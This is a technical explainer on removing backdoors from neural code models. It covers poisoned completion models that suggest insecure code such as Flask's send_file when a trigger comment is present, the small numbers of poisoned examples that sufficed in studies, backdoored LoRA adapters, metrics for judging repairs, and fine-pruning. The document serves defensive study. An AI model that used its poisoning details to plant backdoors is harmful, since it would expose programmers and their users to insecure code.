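# Removing Backdoors from Neural Code Models While Preserving Their Coding Performance

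## What a backdoored code model is and what a defender has to work with

A neural code model is a neural network trained on source code. Programmers use such models to complete lines, draft functions, search repositories and flag defects. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training. It appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On all other input the model works as its users expect, so ordinary tests rarely expose the backdoor. Backdoor removal means taking that behaviour out of a trained model while keeping its ability to code.

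Code models do two kinds of work, generation and understanding. Code generation covers completing code and writing programs from a description. Code understanding covers analyzing existing code, such as detecting defects in a function, checking whether two functions do the same job (clone detection), and finding the function in a repository that best matches an English query (code search). An understanding model usually returns a label or a ranking, while a generation model returns a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and generates each one based on those before it.

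Repair depends partly on whether the model classifies or generates. A backdoor in a defect detector can only aim for "defective" or "not defective", so a defender can search for input patterns that flip one answer into the other. In a generation model, the attacker's chosen output could be almost any piece of code. Most of the early defences were built for classifiers, and *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argues that they fail on text generation. Summarisation, where a model describes code in English, falls between the two kinds. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as generation, and leaves out one trigger-finding defence because it was designed for classification. A defence's success on a defect detector is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a completion model.

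### An example: the licence comment

*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) gives an example of a backdoored completion model. A company puts the comment "Terms of usage: See licence.txt" in its source files, and its programmers build web applications with Flask, a Python library. Some of their code has to send visitors files requested by name. Flask has a safe function for this, `send_from_directory`, which checks that the file is in the intended folder. It also has `send_file`, which accepts relative paths, so a visitor who supplies a suitable path may get files from elsewhere on the server. The backdoored model suggests `send_file` in files with the licence comment and `send_from_directory` in other files.

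In this example, the licence comment is the trigger and the unsafe call is the payload, the output the attacker wants. The attacker links the two by poisoning the training data, adding chosen examples that teach the model to produce the payload when it sees the trigger. As Rubel and colleagues point out, programmers will not insert a trigger on an attacker's behalf, so the attacker picks text that is already in the victims' files, and this choice determines who the victims are.

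This makes the defender's task awkward, because the trigger can be an ordinary line and the payload can be code that clean models also sometimes write. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) checked the second point in *TROJANPUZZLE* before they poisoned any model. They gave a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an open code model, prompts that called for the safe Flask function. With one attempt per prompt, the model wrote the unsafe call, `send_file`, 2.5% of the time. With ten attempts, it did so at least once for 12.5% of the prompts. A repaired model that still occasionally writes `send_file` may therefore have returned to normal behavior.

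Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, put the goal of a repair into symbols. Let $x$ be a prompt, $\tau(x)$ the same prompt with the trigger in it, $\theta$ the weights of the backdoored model and $\theta'$ the weights after repair. Then the repair should satisfy

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

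The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and answer every other prompt as it did before. Both conditions take the backdoored model's own behaviour on clean prompts as the standard, so a perfect repair leaves any flaws in that behaviour unchanged.

### The parts of the network that repairs act on

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. A neuron whose activation stays near zero on some inputs contributes almost nothing to the network's output on those inputs.

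Nearly all current code models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention block, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. Kim and colleagues write the effect of layer $\ell$ on one token as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}}_{\ell} z^{\text{attn}}_{\ell} + W^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell} z^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell}.$$

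The vector $h$ is a running total that passes up through the layers. Each $z$ holds the activations inside a block, and each $W$ is the matrix that turns those activations into an addition to $h$. A defender can intervene on either $z$ or $W$. Pruning disables a neuron in the feed-forward block by setting its entry in $z^{\text{mlp}}$ to zero. Weight editing changes $W$, which alters what the whole block can add.

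Developers usually pre-train a model on a very large body of text and code, then fine-tune it on a smaller set for a particular purpose. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, and together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as $W$. The two matrices are stored in a small file called a LoRA adapter, which anyone with the base model can download and merge into it.

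### From poisoned completions to poisoned adapters

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) were the first to poison code completion. They used Pythia, an older recurrent network that Microsoft had deployed in its Visual Studio editor, and a version of the language model GPT-2 that they trained on code from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. Their payloads were insecure choices that programmers already make by mistake. One was ECB, an encryption mode that reveals repetition in a text because it encrypts identical blocks identically, and another was an obsolete version of the SSL protocol.

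They compared two attacks. In model poisoning, the attacker fine-tunes the finished model directly, while in data poisoning the attacker only gets files into the training corpus. Data poisoning is weaker but open to far more people, since anyone can publish a repository. With poisoned files in its corpus, GPT-2 went from never suggesting ECB first as the encryption mode to always suggesting it first, and the rate for the obsolete protocol rose from 2.2% to 90.5%. Accuracy on ordinary completions barely changed, with the right answer among the top five suggestions in 92.6 to 92.9% of cases, compared with 92.7% for the clean model.

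Schuster and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, as in the licence-comment case, where the payload should appear only in files with some identifying feature, such as a copyright line or the name of a project's own module. With model poisoning, GPT-2 ranked ECB first in 73.6% of cases in the targeted files and 0.3% elsewhere. Data poisoning was less selective, with 49.5% in the targeted files and 22.0% elsewhere. Because a backdoor can also affect files without the trigger, a defender who looks only at triggered inputs will miss part of the damage.

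Those experiments used at least 800 poisoned files per attack. To find out how few are enough, Wang and colleagues planted 20 poisoned functions in a collection of Java code. They chose 20 because half of the repositories in the collection contribute at least that many functions, so one malicious repository could supply them all. They then trained summarisation models and measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. With 300,000 training examples and the same line of dead code as the trigger every time, the rate was 82.9% for CodeT5, 61.1% for its successor CodeT5+ and zero for PLBART.

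The 82.9% is the top of the range. When the training set grew to its full 454,451 examples, the same trigger worked on 2.2% of inputs for CodeT5 and 2.9% for CodeT5+, and the best result for any trigger was 14.1%. The team had also trained with a batch size of one, which favours the attacker because the weights change after every example. In a separate test with one poisoned example per thousand, average success fell from above 80% at batch size one to below 5% at batch size 32. The proportion of poisoned examples is still a poor guide to the danger. One poisoned example in a training set of 10,000 had no effect on CodeT5 or CodeT5+, but 20 in a set of 200,000, the same proportion, gave both models a working backdoor with every type of trigger.

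Many users never see the training set, because they download a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) or an adapter. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested backdoors in adapters for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to label prompts as hostile or harmless, so the result applies to code models only by analogy. Adding ten poisoned examples to 546 clean ones had almost no effect, with an attack success rate of 1.7%. Adding twenty-five gave a rate of 100%, and accuracy on clean prompts was 95.7%, the same as for an unpoisoned adapter. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed only 15 poisoned examples. To locate the backdoor, Lelle overwrote the activations at the output matrix of the feed-forward block ($W^{\text{mlp}}$ in the formula above) in the middle and later layers, which cut the response to the trigger from 73.3% to 3.3%.

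Inspecting the adapter file offers little protection. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the difficulty of inspecting LoRA weights among the supply-chain risks of shared adapters, and describes an attack that produced backdoored versions of six public adapters without their original training data. Lelle found a weight statistic that perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its score dropped to 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter model, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

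### What the defender has

A defender's options depend on their access to the model and its training. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model trainer, who holds the training data and controls training, from a model recipient, who holds a finished model and its weights. Most removal methods are for the recipient. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's interface, without the weights, can use none of them.

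Clean code is the next resource, and usually the easiest to get. Fine-pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean inputs and then retrains, assumes a small but representative set from a trustworthy source. Min and colleagues retrain under an added constraint with just 100 clean examples. If the defender samples this data from a poisoned corpus, a larger sample is more likely to include a poisoned example. In the corpus with 20 poisoned examples in 300,000, a random sample of 100 functions would include at least one less than 1% of the time, while a sample of 10,000 would do so nearly half the time.

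A recipient could compare a suspect model directly with a clean reference model, meaning a comparable model without the backdoor, but often does not have one. The user of an adapter is a little better off because the base model is public and the user can check its files against published hashes. Removing the adapter is certain to remove its backdoor, but it also removes the skill the user downloaded it for.

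The last resource is knowledge of the trigger. Kim and colleagues' weight-editing method requires another tool to identify the trigger first, but it needs neither a reference model nor any of the original data. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do, but not what triggers it. The defender plants a second, known backdoor with the same aim, then trains the model to remove both. The table lists what each family of methods typically needs, though individual methods may differ.

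| Family of methods | Model weights | Clean examples | Original training data | Clean reference model | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning and retraining | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Constrained retraining | yes | yes, sometimes only 100 | no | no | no |
| Planting and removing a dummy backdoor | yes | yes | no | no | no, but the attacker's aim |
| Trigger inversion and unlearning | yes | yes | no | no | no, the search must find it |
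| Weight editing | yes | ordinary prompts | no | no | yes |
| Filtering the data and training again | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Guarding the output | yes, left unchanged | no | no | often | no |

Training a new model from scratch removes the backdoor only if the training data is clean. A recipient of the model doesn't have the data. A trainer does, but it still contains the poisoned examples, and finding 20 of them among 300,000 is hard. Wang and colleagues tried a standard filter, the spectral signature, which flags examples whose internal representations are outliers. It caught none of the 20, and none of the 8 in a smaller set of 10,000. Schuster and colleagues tested another filter under conditions that favored it, including access to examples from the attacker's own poisoned files. For the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2, it flagged 86% of the poisoned files but also 81% of the legitimate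 ones.

Large code models are also expensive to train. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues trained their GPT-2 model in about 12 hours on a single graphics card. The largest CodeGen model has 16.1 billion parameters, and its Python version went through three successive rounds of training. Aghakhani and colleagues say that developers start from somebody else's pre-trained model because of the expense and the amount of data required. By comparison, Min and colleagues' constrained retraining of a 13-billion-parameter code model took under four minutes on one processor.

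## Measuring backdoor activation and coding ability

A defender judges a repair by testing the model before and after it. Prompts containing the trigger show how well the backdoor still works, and ordinary programming tasks show the repair's effect on coding ability. The results depend on how the defender counts activations and solved tasks, and both measurements have enough sampling error to hide a real change or suggest a false one.

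### Counting payloads

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload. It depends on what the tester counts as the payload and how many answers the tester draws for each prompt. Kim and colleagues use 200 triggered prompts per attack and take one answer to each by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. In their code backdoor, the payload is a line that assigns a fake API key, and an answer counts only if it contains that exact string, including capitalization. They use a looser test for a backdoor that makes a chat model refuse requests, counting any answer that contains a word such as "sorry", even if the rest is helpful.

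Rubel and colleagues instead sample ten completions for each of up to 120 prompts. They report the average share of insecure completions and attack@10, the share of prompts with at least one insecure completion among the ten. For a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model with a backdoor for unsafe file loading, the average was 41% and attack@10 was 79%.

The percentage of completions that are insecure doesn't determine the percentage of prompts that produce at least one. If each completion had an independent 5% chance of being insecure, 40% of prompts would produce at least one insecure completion in ten tries. In one of Rubel and colleagues' tests without the trigger, 5% of completions contained the unsafe Flask call `send_file`, but only 15% of prompts produced it, because the insecure completions were concentrated on a few prompts.

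Suppose a repaired model gets 100 triggered prompts. It never writes the payload on 80 of them, and writes it in two out of ten completions on each of the other 20. The average rate is 4% and attack@10 is 20%. Greedy decoding would probably give a rate of zero, since the safe completion is more likely on every prompt. A programmer who accepts the first sampled suggestion has a 4% chance of getting insecure code, while one who asks for ten suggestions has a 20% chance of seeing some.

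For a classifier, such as a defect detector, the payload is the label the attacker wants. The ASR should exclude inputs for which that label is already correct. Otherwise, if the attacker wants "not defective", correctly labeling a sound function counts as a successful attack.

### The untriggered payload rate

An ASR of zero is the right target only if a normal model never produces the payload. That holds for Kim and colleagues' fake API key, which their backdoored models wrote in at most one of 200 answers to prompts without the trigger. But Aghakhani and colleagues' unpoisoned CodeGen model sometimes wrote `send_file`, so zero is not the right target for that payload.

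The ASR should therefore be compared with the untriggered payload rate, the share of prompts without the trigger that still produce the payload. The tester should use the same prompts, sampling settings and scoring rule for both, and leave out only the trigger. After Rubel and colleagues pruned and retrained one model, 29% of triggered prompts still produced `send_file` at least once in ten completions, compared with 23% of prompts without the trigger. The trigger now made little difference, though from the 29% alone the repair would seem to have failed.

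The gap between the triggered and untriggered rates isn't enough either, because a repair can narrow it by raising the untriggered rate. In the same model, the untriggered rate was 15% before pruning and rose afterward, so some of the narrowing came from more insecure code on ordinary prompts, although a rise of that size on 120 prompts could be chance. A backdoor can also cause insecure code in untriggered files, as it did in Schuster and colleagues' poisoned GPT-2, and then the unrepaired model's untriggered rate is too high to serve as a standard. The best standard is the rate of a comparable clean model. A defender without one should report both rates before and after the repair.

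### Coding ability and pass@k

Backdoor studies on general language models often report coding ability badly or not at all. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set of measures: attack success rate (ASR), accuracy on the fine-tuning task, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model could keep its MMLU score and still write worse programs.

Researchers usually test code generation by running the generated programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem gives the model a function's name, arguments and description, and has an average of 7.7 unit tests. A solution is correct if it passes them all. Comparing its text with a reference solution is a poor substitute because many different programs do the same job. Chen and colleagues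 found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap. MBPP is a similar set of short Python problems, with 500 test tasks.

The standard score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes. Drawing exactly $k$ programs per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ that pass, and compute

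$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ programs from the $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose $k$ that all fail. Their ratio is the chance that every program in a random selection of $k$ fails. If fewer than $k$ programs failed, any selection of $k$ must include a correct one, so the score is 1. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

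If 3 of 10 programs pass for a problem, pass@1 is $1 - 7/10 = 0.30$. For pass@5, there are 21 ways to choose five of the seven failures and 252 ways to choose any five of the ten programs, so the score is $1 - 21/252 = 0.917$. If the model fails a second problem in all ten attempts, its pass@5 averages 0.458 over the two problems.

The shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.3)^5$ underestimates on average, and gives 0.832 for the first problem. For large $n$ the binomial coefficients become very large, so software multiplies fractions instead. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, includes a short function that does this. In the example it computes $1 - \frac{3}{8} \times \frac{4}{9} \times \frac{5}{10}$, which is again 0.917.

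The formula assumes that the $n$ programs are sampled independently for the same prompt and that $n$ is reasonably large compared with $k$. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases as $n$, which measures something else.

A tester also has to use the same $k$ and sampling settings before and after the repair. Chen and colleagues' Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. For one 679-million-parameter version, the best sampling temperature (which controls how random the choices are) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Changing the temperature between tests could therefore look like an effect of the repair. Pass@1 matters most for a tool that shows one suggestion, since pass@100 can stay high in a model that has become much less reliable.

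Passing HumanEval also doesn't guarantee that a solution is correct. HumanEval+ adds about 764 test cases per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), and catches wrong solutions that pass the original tests. It is therefore more likely to reveal subtle errors introduced by a repair. Neither benchmark covers web servers or encryption, where many payloads would appear. Rubel and colleagues found no general loss of ability from poisoning, but they suspect that suggestions get worse for the modules an attack targets. A repair aimed at the same behaviour could also worsen those suggestions, so a defender needs to include some tasks that use those modules.

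### Perplexity, relative loss and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing code. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A value of 3.5 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three or four equally likely tokens. Because every token contributes, perplexity is a steady measure of broad damage. It says little about whether programs run, and nothing about backdoors. Rubel and colleagues' clean and poisoned 350-million-parameter models all had an average perplexity of 3.52, while pass@100 on HumanEval ranged from 14.9% to 16.9%.

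Relative capability loss is the drop in a score divided by the score before the repair:

$$\text{relative loss} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score before} - \text{score after}}{\text{score before}}.$$

A three-point fall is a relative loss of 5% if the score started at 60%, but 50% if it started at 6%. A negative loss means the score rose. The loss also depends on which tests are included. Kim and colleagues' headline capability loss averages five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They report HumanEval and MBPP separately, so the headline number does not measure coding ability.

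A model can keep all its scores and still behave differently. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this more directly, by comparing the probabilities that the unrepaired model $\theta$ and the repaired model $\theta'$ give to each possible next token $v$ after the same text $s$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_{\theta}(v \mid s) \log \frac{p_{\theta}(v \mid s)}{p_{\theta'}(v \mid s)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. If the backdoored model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the repaired one gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.037 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Greedy decoding would pick the same token from both, so a benchmark that uses it would not detect this change. Kim and colleagues let the backdoored model answer 200 prompts that don't contain the trigger, compute the divergence at every token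 of its answers, and average the results.

KL divergence measures how much a model's output distribution has changed, and the change may be an improvement. In their tests on a Qwen model, the repair with the highest average divergence also had the best general benchmark scores. Divergence from the unrepaired model is even harder to interpret on triggered prompts, where the repair is supposed to change the model's behaviour. A low value can mean that the backdoor is intact, and a high value doesn't show that the new behaviour is good. It is more useful to compare the repaired model's answers to triggered prompts with the unrepaired model's answers to the same prompts without the trigger, which is the standard in Kim and colleagues' definition of a repair.

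### How much of a difference is chance

If none of 200 triggered prompts produces the payload, the true activation rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no payloads is $(1-p)^{200}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 1.5\%$. The upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of prompts, so a defender needs about 3,000 triggered prompts with no payloads to bring it down to 0.1%.

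Completions for the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so ten completions for each of 200 prompts don't count as 2,000 independent trials. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related results as a group. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as those calculated by treating every question as independent.

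For a pass/fail benchmark of $n$ independent tasks with an average score $s$, Miller gives the standard error as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

A model that solves 70% of HumanEval's 164 tasks with one attempt each has a standard error of 3.6 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 77%. On MBPP's 500 tasks, the standard error at the same score is 2.0 points. Many reported losses after a repair are smaller than either standard error.

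Greedy decoding makes a run largely repeatable, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the 164 tasks are still a small sample of the programming that a model might have to do. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between tasks. Sampling several answers per task is better, though the gain is limited. In Miller's example, where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1, four answers per task halve the variance of the average score, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

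On HumanEval, Kim and colleagues' weight edit raised one backdoored Qwen model's score from 61.6% to 68.3%, a net gain of 11 tasks, and lowered another's from 66.5% to 64.0%, a net loss of four. We can't tell from the totals alone whether either change is more than chance, because they leave out how many tasks each model newly passed and how many it newly failed.

A paired comparison uses this missing information. The tester runs both versions of the model on the same tasks and compares their results on each one. In the table's invented example, the score falls from 115 tasks to 110, or by 3.0 points.

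| | Passes after repair | Fails after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before repair | 105 | 10 |
| Failed before repair | 5 | 44 |

If $d_i$ is the change on task $i$ (1, 0 or −1), the standard error of the average change is $\sqrt{\text{Var}(d)/n}$, which is 2.4 points here. Treating the two runs as unrelated would give 5.1 points. Pairing reduces the error because both versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty cancel out.

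McNemar's test uses only the 15 tasks whose results changed. If the repair had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as ten to five would occur 30% of the time. If only five tasks had changed, all five would change in the same direction 6% of the time, so even five losses and no gains would be weak evidence of harm. But the lack of a significant loss doesn't prove that the model kept its coding ability. The 95% interval in this example runs from a loss of 7.7 points to a gain of 1.6, so a serious loss remains possible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by setting the largest acceptable difference in advance and comparing two samples from the same model to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. The second check matters because, as *evalci*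 (2026) points out, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

To test whether a backdoor works, Rubel and colleagues use McNemar's test to compare each prompt with and without the trigger. For the average rate, they count a triggered prompt as insecure only if at least seven of its ten completions are insecure, but an untriggered prompt needs only two. These thresholds make it hard to declare an attack successful. That is sensible when studying attacks, but it is wrong when certifying a repair, because a backdoor that still works could pass as removed. One of their triggers raised the average rate of insecure completions from 5% to 17%, and the test didn't find the increase significant.

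When defenders compare several repairs, the best result may be due to luck. Comparing five repairs pairwise takes ten tests, which at a 5% false positive rate per test would produce one false difference in every two studies on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that ranking several models requires pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. A defender who chose a repair for its low ASR should also remeasure its ASR on new prompts.

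### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

Even a precise ASR counts only the outputs that match its scoring rule. A model has an ASR of zero if it returns nothing, replaces the attacker's insecure call with a different insecure call, or writes the planted API key with one character changed.

A researcher trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a general chat model, to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a trigger appeared, then tried to suppress the backdoor by subtracting a vector from the activations at one layer. At layer 20, this reduced the ASR to below 5%, but 69.5% of the answers now read "Sorry. I can not help with that." Under the exact-match rule, these counted as successful repairs, although the user still got a refusal.

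The researcher then scored whether the answers were any good, using

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers with the trigger, after repair}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}.$$

This score is zero when triggered prompts get answers as good as ordinary ones, and one when they never get a good answer. At the best layer, layer 11, 30% of triggered answers were good, against an expected 66%, so the score was 0.54. The repair had restored a little under half of the lost quality, although the attack success rate (ASR) suggested that it had removed about 95% of the backdoor. Choosing the layer by ASR had led to a worse repair at layer 20, which produced about a tenth as many good answers as layer 11.

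Another language model judged those answers, and it agreed with carefully checked human labels about 95% of the time. An error rate of about 5% matters little when half the answers are bad, but it is too high to show that fewer than 1% are bad unless the tester corrects for the judge's mistakes.

Defenders can use unit tests for much of the evaluation of a repaired code model. They can run the model on programming tasks with and without the suspected trigger and compare the pass rates task by task. If the model solves 66% of the tasks without the trigger and 33% with it, the trigger still has a large effect, even if the payload never appears. The set must also include tasks where the payload could appear. A HumanEval problem about adding up a list doesn't require `send_file`, so the set should include functions that serve files. These should have one test that requests a permitted file and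 another that tries to reach a file outside the folder. If the model's code passes the first test and fails the second, it works but is insecure, whichever function it uses.

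## How pruning inactive neurons and retraining works

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) introduced fine-pruning for image and speech classifiers, and other researchers later adapted it to code models. The method removes inactive neurons and then retrains the network. The idea came from an earlier finding that triggers activate neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. A network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy must have had spare capacity, and Liu and colleagues expected the backdoor to use it.

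### The procedure

The defender sets some clean examples aside for testing and then follows these steps:

1. Run clean examples through the model and record each neuron's activation. Over $N$ inputs, the mean activation of neuron $j$ is $\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_j(x_i)$.
2. Rank the neurons from the lowest mean to the highest.
3. Disable the lowest-ranked neuron that still works, and measure accuracy on the clean test examples.
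4. Repeat step 3 until accuracy has fallen past a set limit.
5. Retrain the pruned model on clean data, with a lower learning rate than in the original training.

Liu and colleagues stopped pruning when accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. That limit is still in use, for example in the pruning baseline of *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025).

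Pruning went through three phases. It first removed neurons that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changed neither accuracy nor the attack success rate. It then removed neurons that responded only to the trigger, so the attack success rate fell while accuracy held steady. Finally, it removed neurons that clean inputs use, and accuracy began to fall. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so the drop in accuracy is the only signal to stop.

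The table shows these steps for an invented layer of six neurons, tested on four clean inputs. Before pruning, the model has an accuracy of 90% and an attack success rate of 95%. The defender can't see the columns for the triggered input and the attack success rate.

| Neuron | Activation on four clean inputs | Mean | Activation on a triggered input | Accuracy after removal | Attack success rate after removal |
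|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 90% | 95% |
| B | 0, 0, 0.04, 0 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 90% | 60% |
| C | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 89% | 5% |
| D | 0, 0, 1.2, 0 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 84% | 5% |
| E | 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | not removed | not removed |
| F | 1.5, 1.3, 1.6, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.4 | not removed | not removed |

Removing D brings accuracy to six points below its starting value, which exceeds the allowed drop of four points. The defender therefore restores D and retrains the model without A, B and C.

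Neuron D also shows how pruning can damage a code model. It is inactive on most inputs but essential for one, as a neuron might be if it mattered only for a rarely used library. If the clean examples had not included the third input, D's mean activation would have been zero. The defender would have removed it before C, the accuracy test would have shown no loss, and retraining on the same examples would not have restored the ability.

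### Why the method needs both steps

Retraining alone has little effect on a silent neuron. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the weight's effect on the error. Let $v_j$ be a weight that carries neuron $j$'s activation $a_j$ to the next layer, and let $\delta$ be the rate at which the error changes with the next layer's input. Then the gradient for that weight on one example is

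$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \delta\, a_j,$$

which is zero if the neuron is silent. If $\delta$ were 0.5 on every clean input in the example above, the average gradient would be 0.5 for neuron E and 0.005 for neuron B, a hundred times smaller. The networks that Liu and colleagues tested used ReLU, a function that outputs zero for every negative input. With ReLU, the weights leading into a silent neuron get no gradient either. Clean retraining therefore leaves a dormant backdoor almost untouched.

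Pruning alone fails if the attacker puts the backdoor in neurons that also do ordinary work. Liu and colleagues built such an attack to test their defence. In their face recognition network, about 84% of the neurons in the pruned layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered inputs and served as decoys. Pruning removed the decoys first, and by the time the attack success rate fell, accuracy on clean faces was below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for an ordinary backdoor.

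Retraining can update these shared neurons because clean inputs activate them, which gives them a gradient. The table shows the original results for both kinds of backdoor.

| Task | Backdoor | Attack success, no repair | After retraining only | After pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face recognition | in shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
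| Speech recognition | ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech recognition | in shared neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | in shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

After pruning and retraining, accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 points, and it rose on traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack counted as successful if the model gave any wrong answer, which makes it easier to carry out and harder to remove.

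The explanation doesn't fit the ordinary face backdoor, which retraining alone removed completely even though its neurons should have had almost no gradient. Either those neurons were more active than expected, or retraining changed the surrounding layers enough to disconnect them.

### Adapting the method to a transformer

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network, because changes to later layers affect its behaviour more. Transformers have no convolutional layers, so researchers had to prune elsewhere. Schuster and colleagues pruned the last layer of their GPT-2 model, removing 80% of the units in its output vector, which the model uses to predict the next token.

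Aghakhani and colleagues pruned inside the feed-forward blocks instead. In a standard feed-forward block, the vector of activations is

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b),$$

where $x$ is the block's input, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b$ are stored weights and biases, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. Each entry of $z$ is one neuron. The 350-million-parameter CodeGen model has 4,096 of these neurons in each of its 20 layers, or 81,920 in all.

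Aghakhani and colleagues removed 82 neurons at a time, 0.1% of the total, because testing the model after every removal would have taken thousands of tests. Performance first dropped sharply after they had removed 4% of the neurons, in about 40 steps. They continued to 10% in steps of one percentage point and found a second sharp drop at 8%. The drops came at the same points whichever attack had poisoned the model. The researchers then retrained a version of the model pruned to each of these points.

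These percentages are shares of neurons and are unrelated to the original method's 4% limit on lost accuracy. They come from one model and one set of clean files. Rubel and colleagues tested the same two shares on their own CodeGen models, but a defender with a different model should repeat the search.

In the image and speech networks, the backdoor's success rate fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the neurons in the pruned layer were removed, and accuracy was still close to its original level. CodeGen's performance dropped after 4% of its neurons were removed. The comparison is loose because the first figure is for a single layer and the second is for a whole model. Still, a defender who has to stop at 4% is much less likely to remove the backdoor by pruning and must rely more on retraining.

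Many newer models use a gated feed-forward block. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, give its formula, which in the notation used here is

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. The product can be negative, so an active neuron can have a mean of zero. For example, a neuron that alternates between 2 and −2 would be among the first pruned if neurons were ranked by their mean. Ranking by the mean absolute value, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |z_j(x_i)|$, avoids this.

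The non-linear function also affects how a defender should disable a neuron. Rubel and colleagues set the neuron's incoming weights and bias to zero. With GELU, a smooth function common in transformers, the neuron then outputs zero but still has a gradient, so retraining could switch it on again. Its outgoing weights might still be the ones the attacker trained. If the defender also sets the outgoing weights to zero, both sets of weights have a gradient of zero and the neuron stays off.

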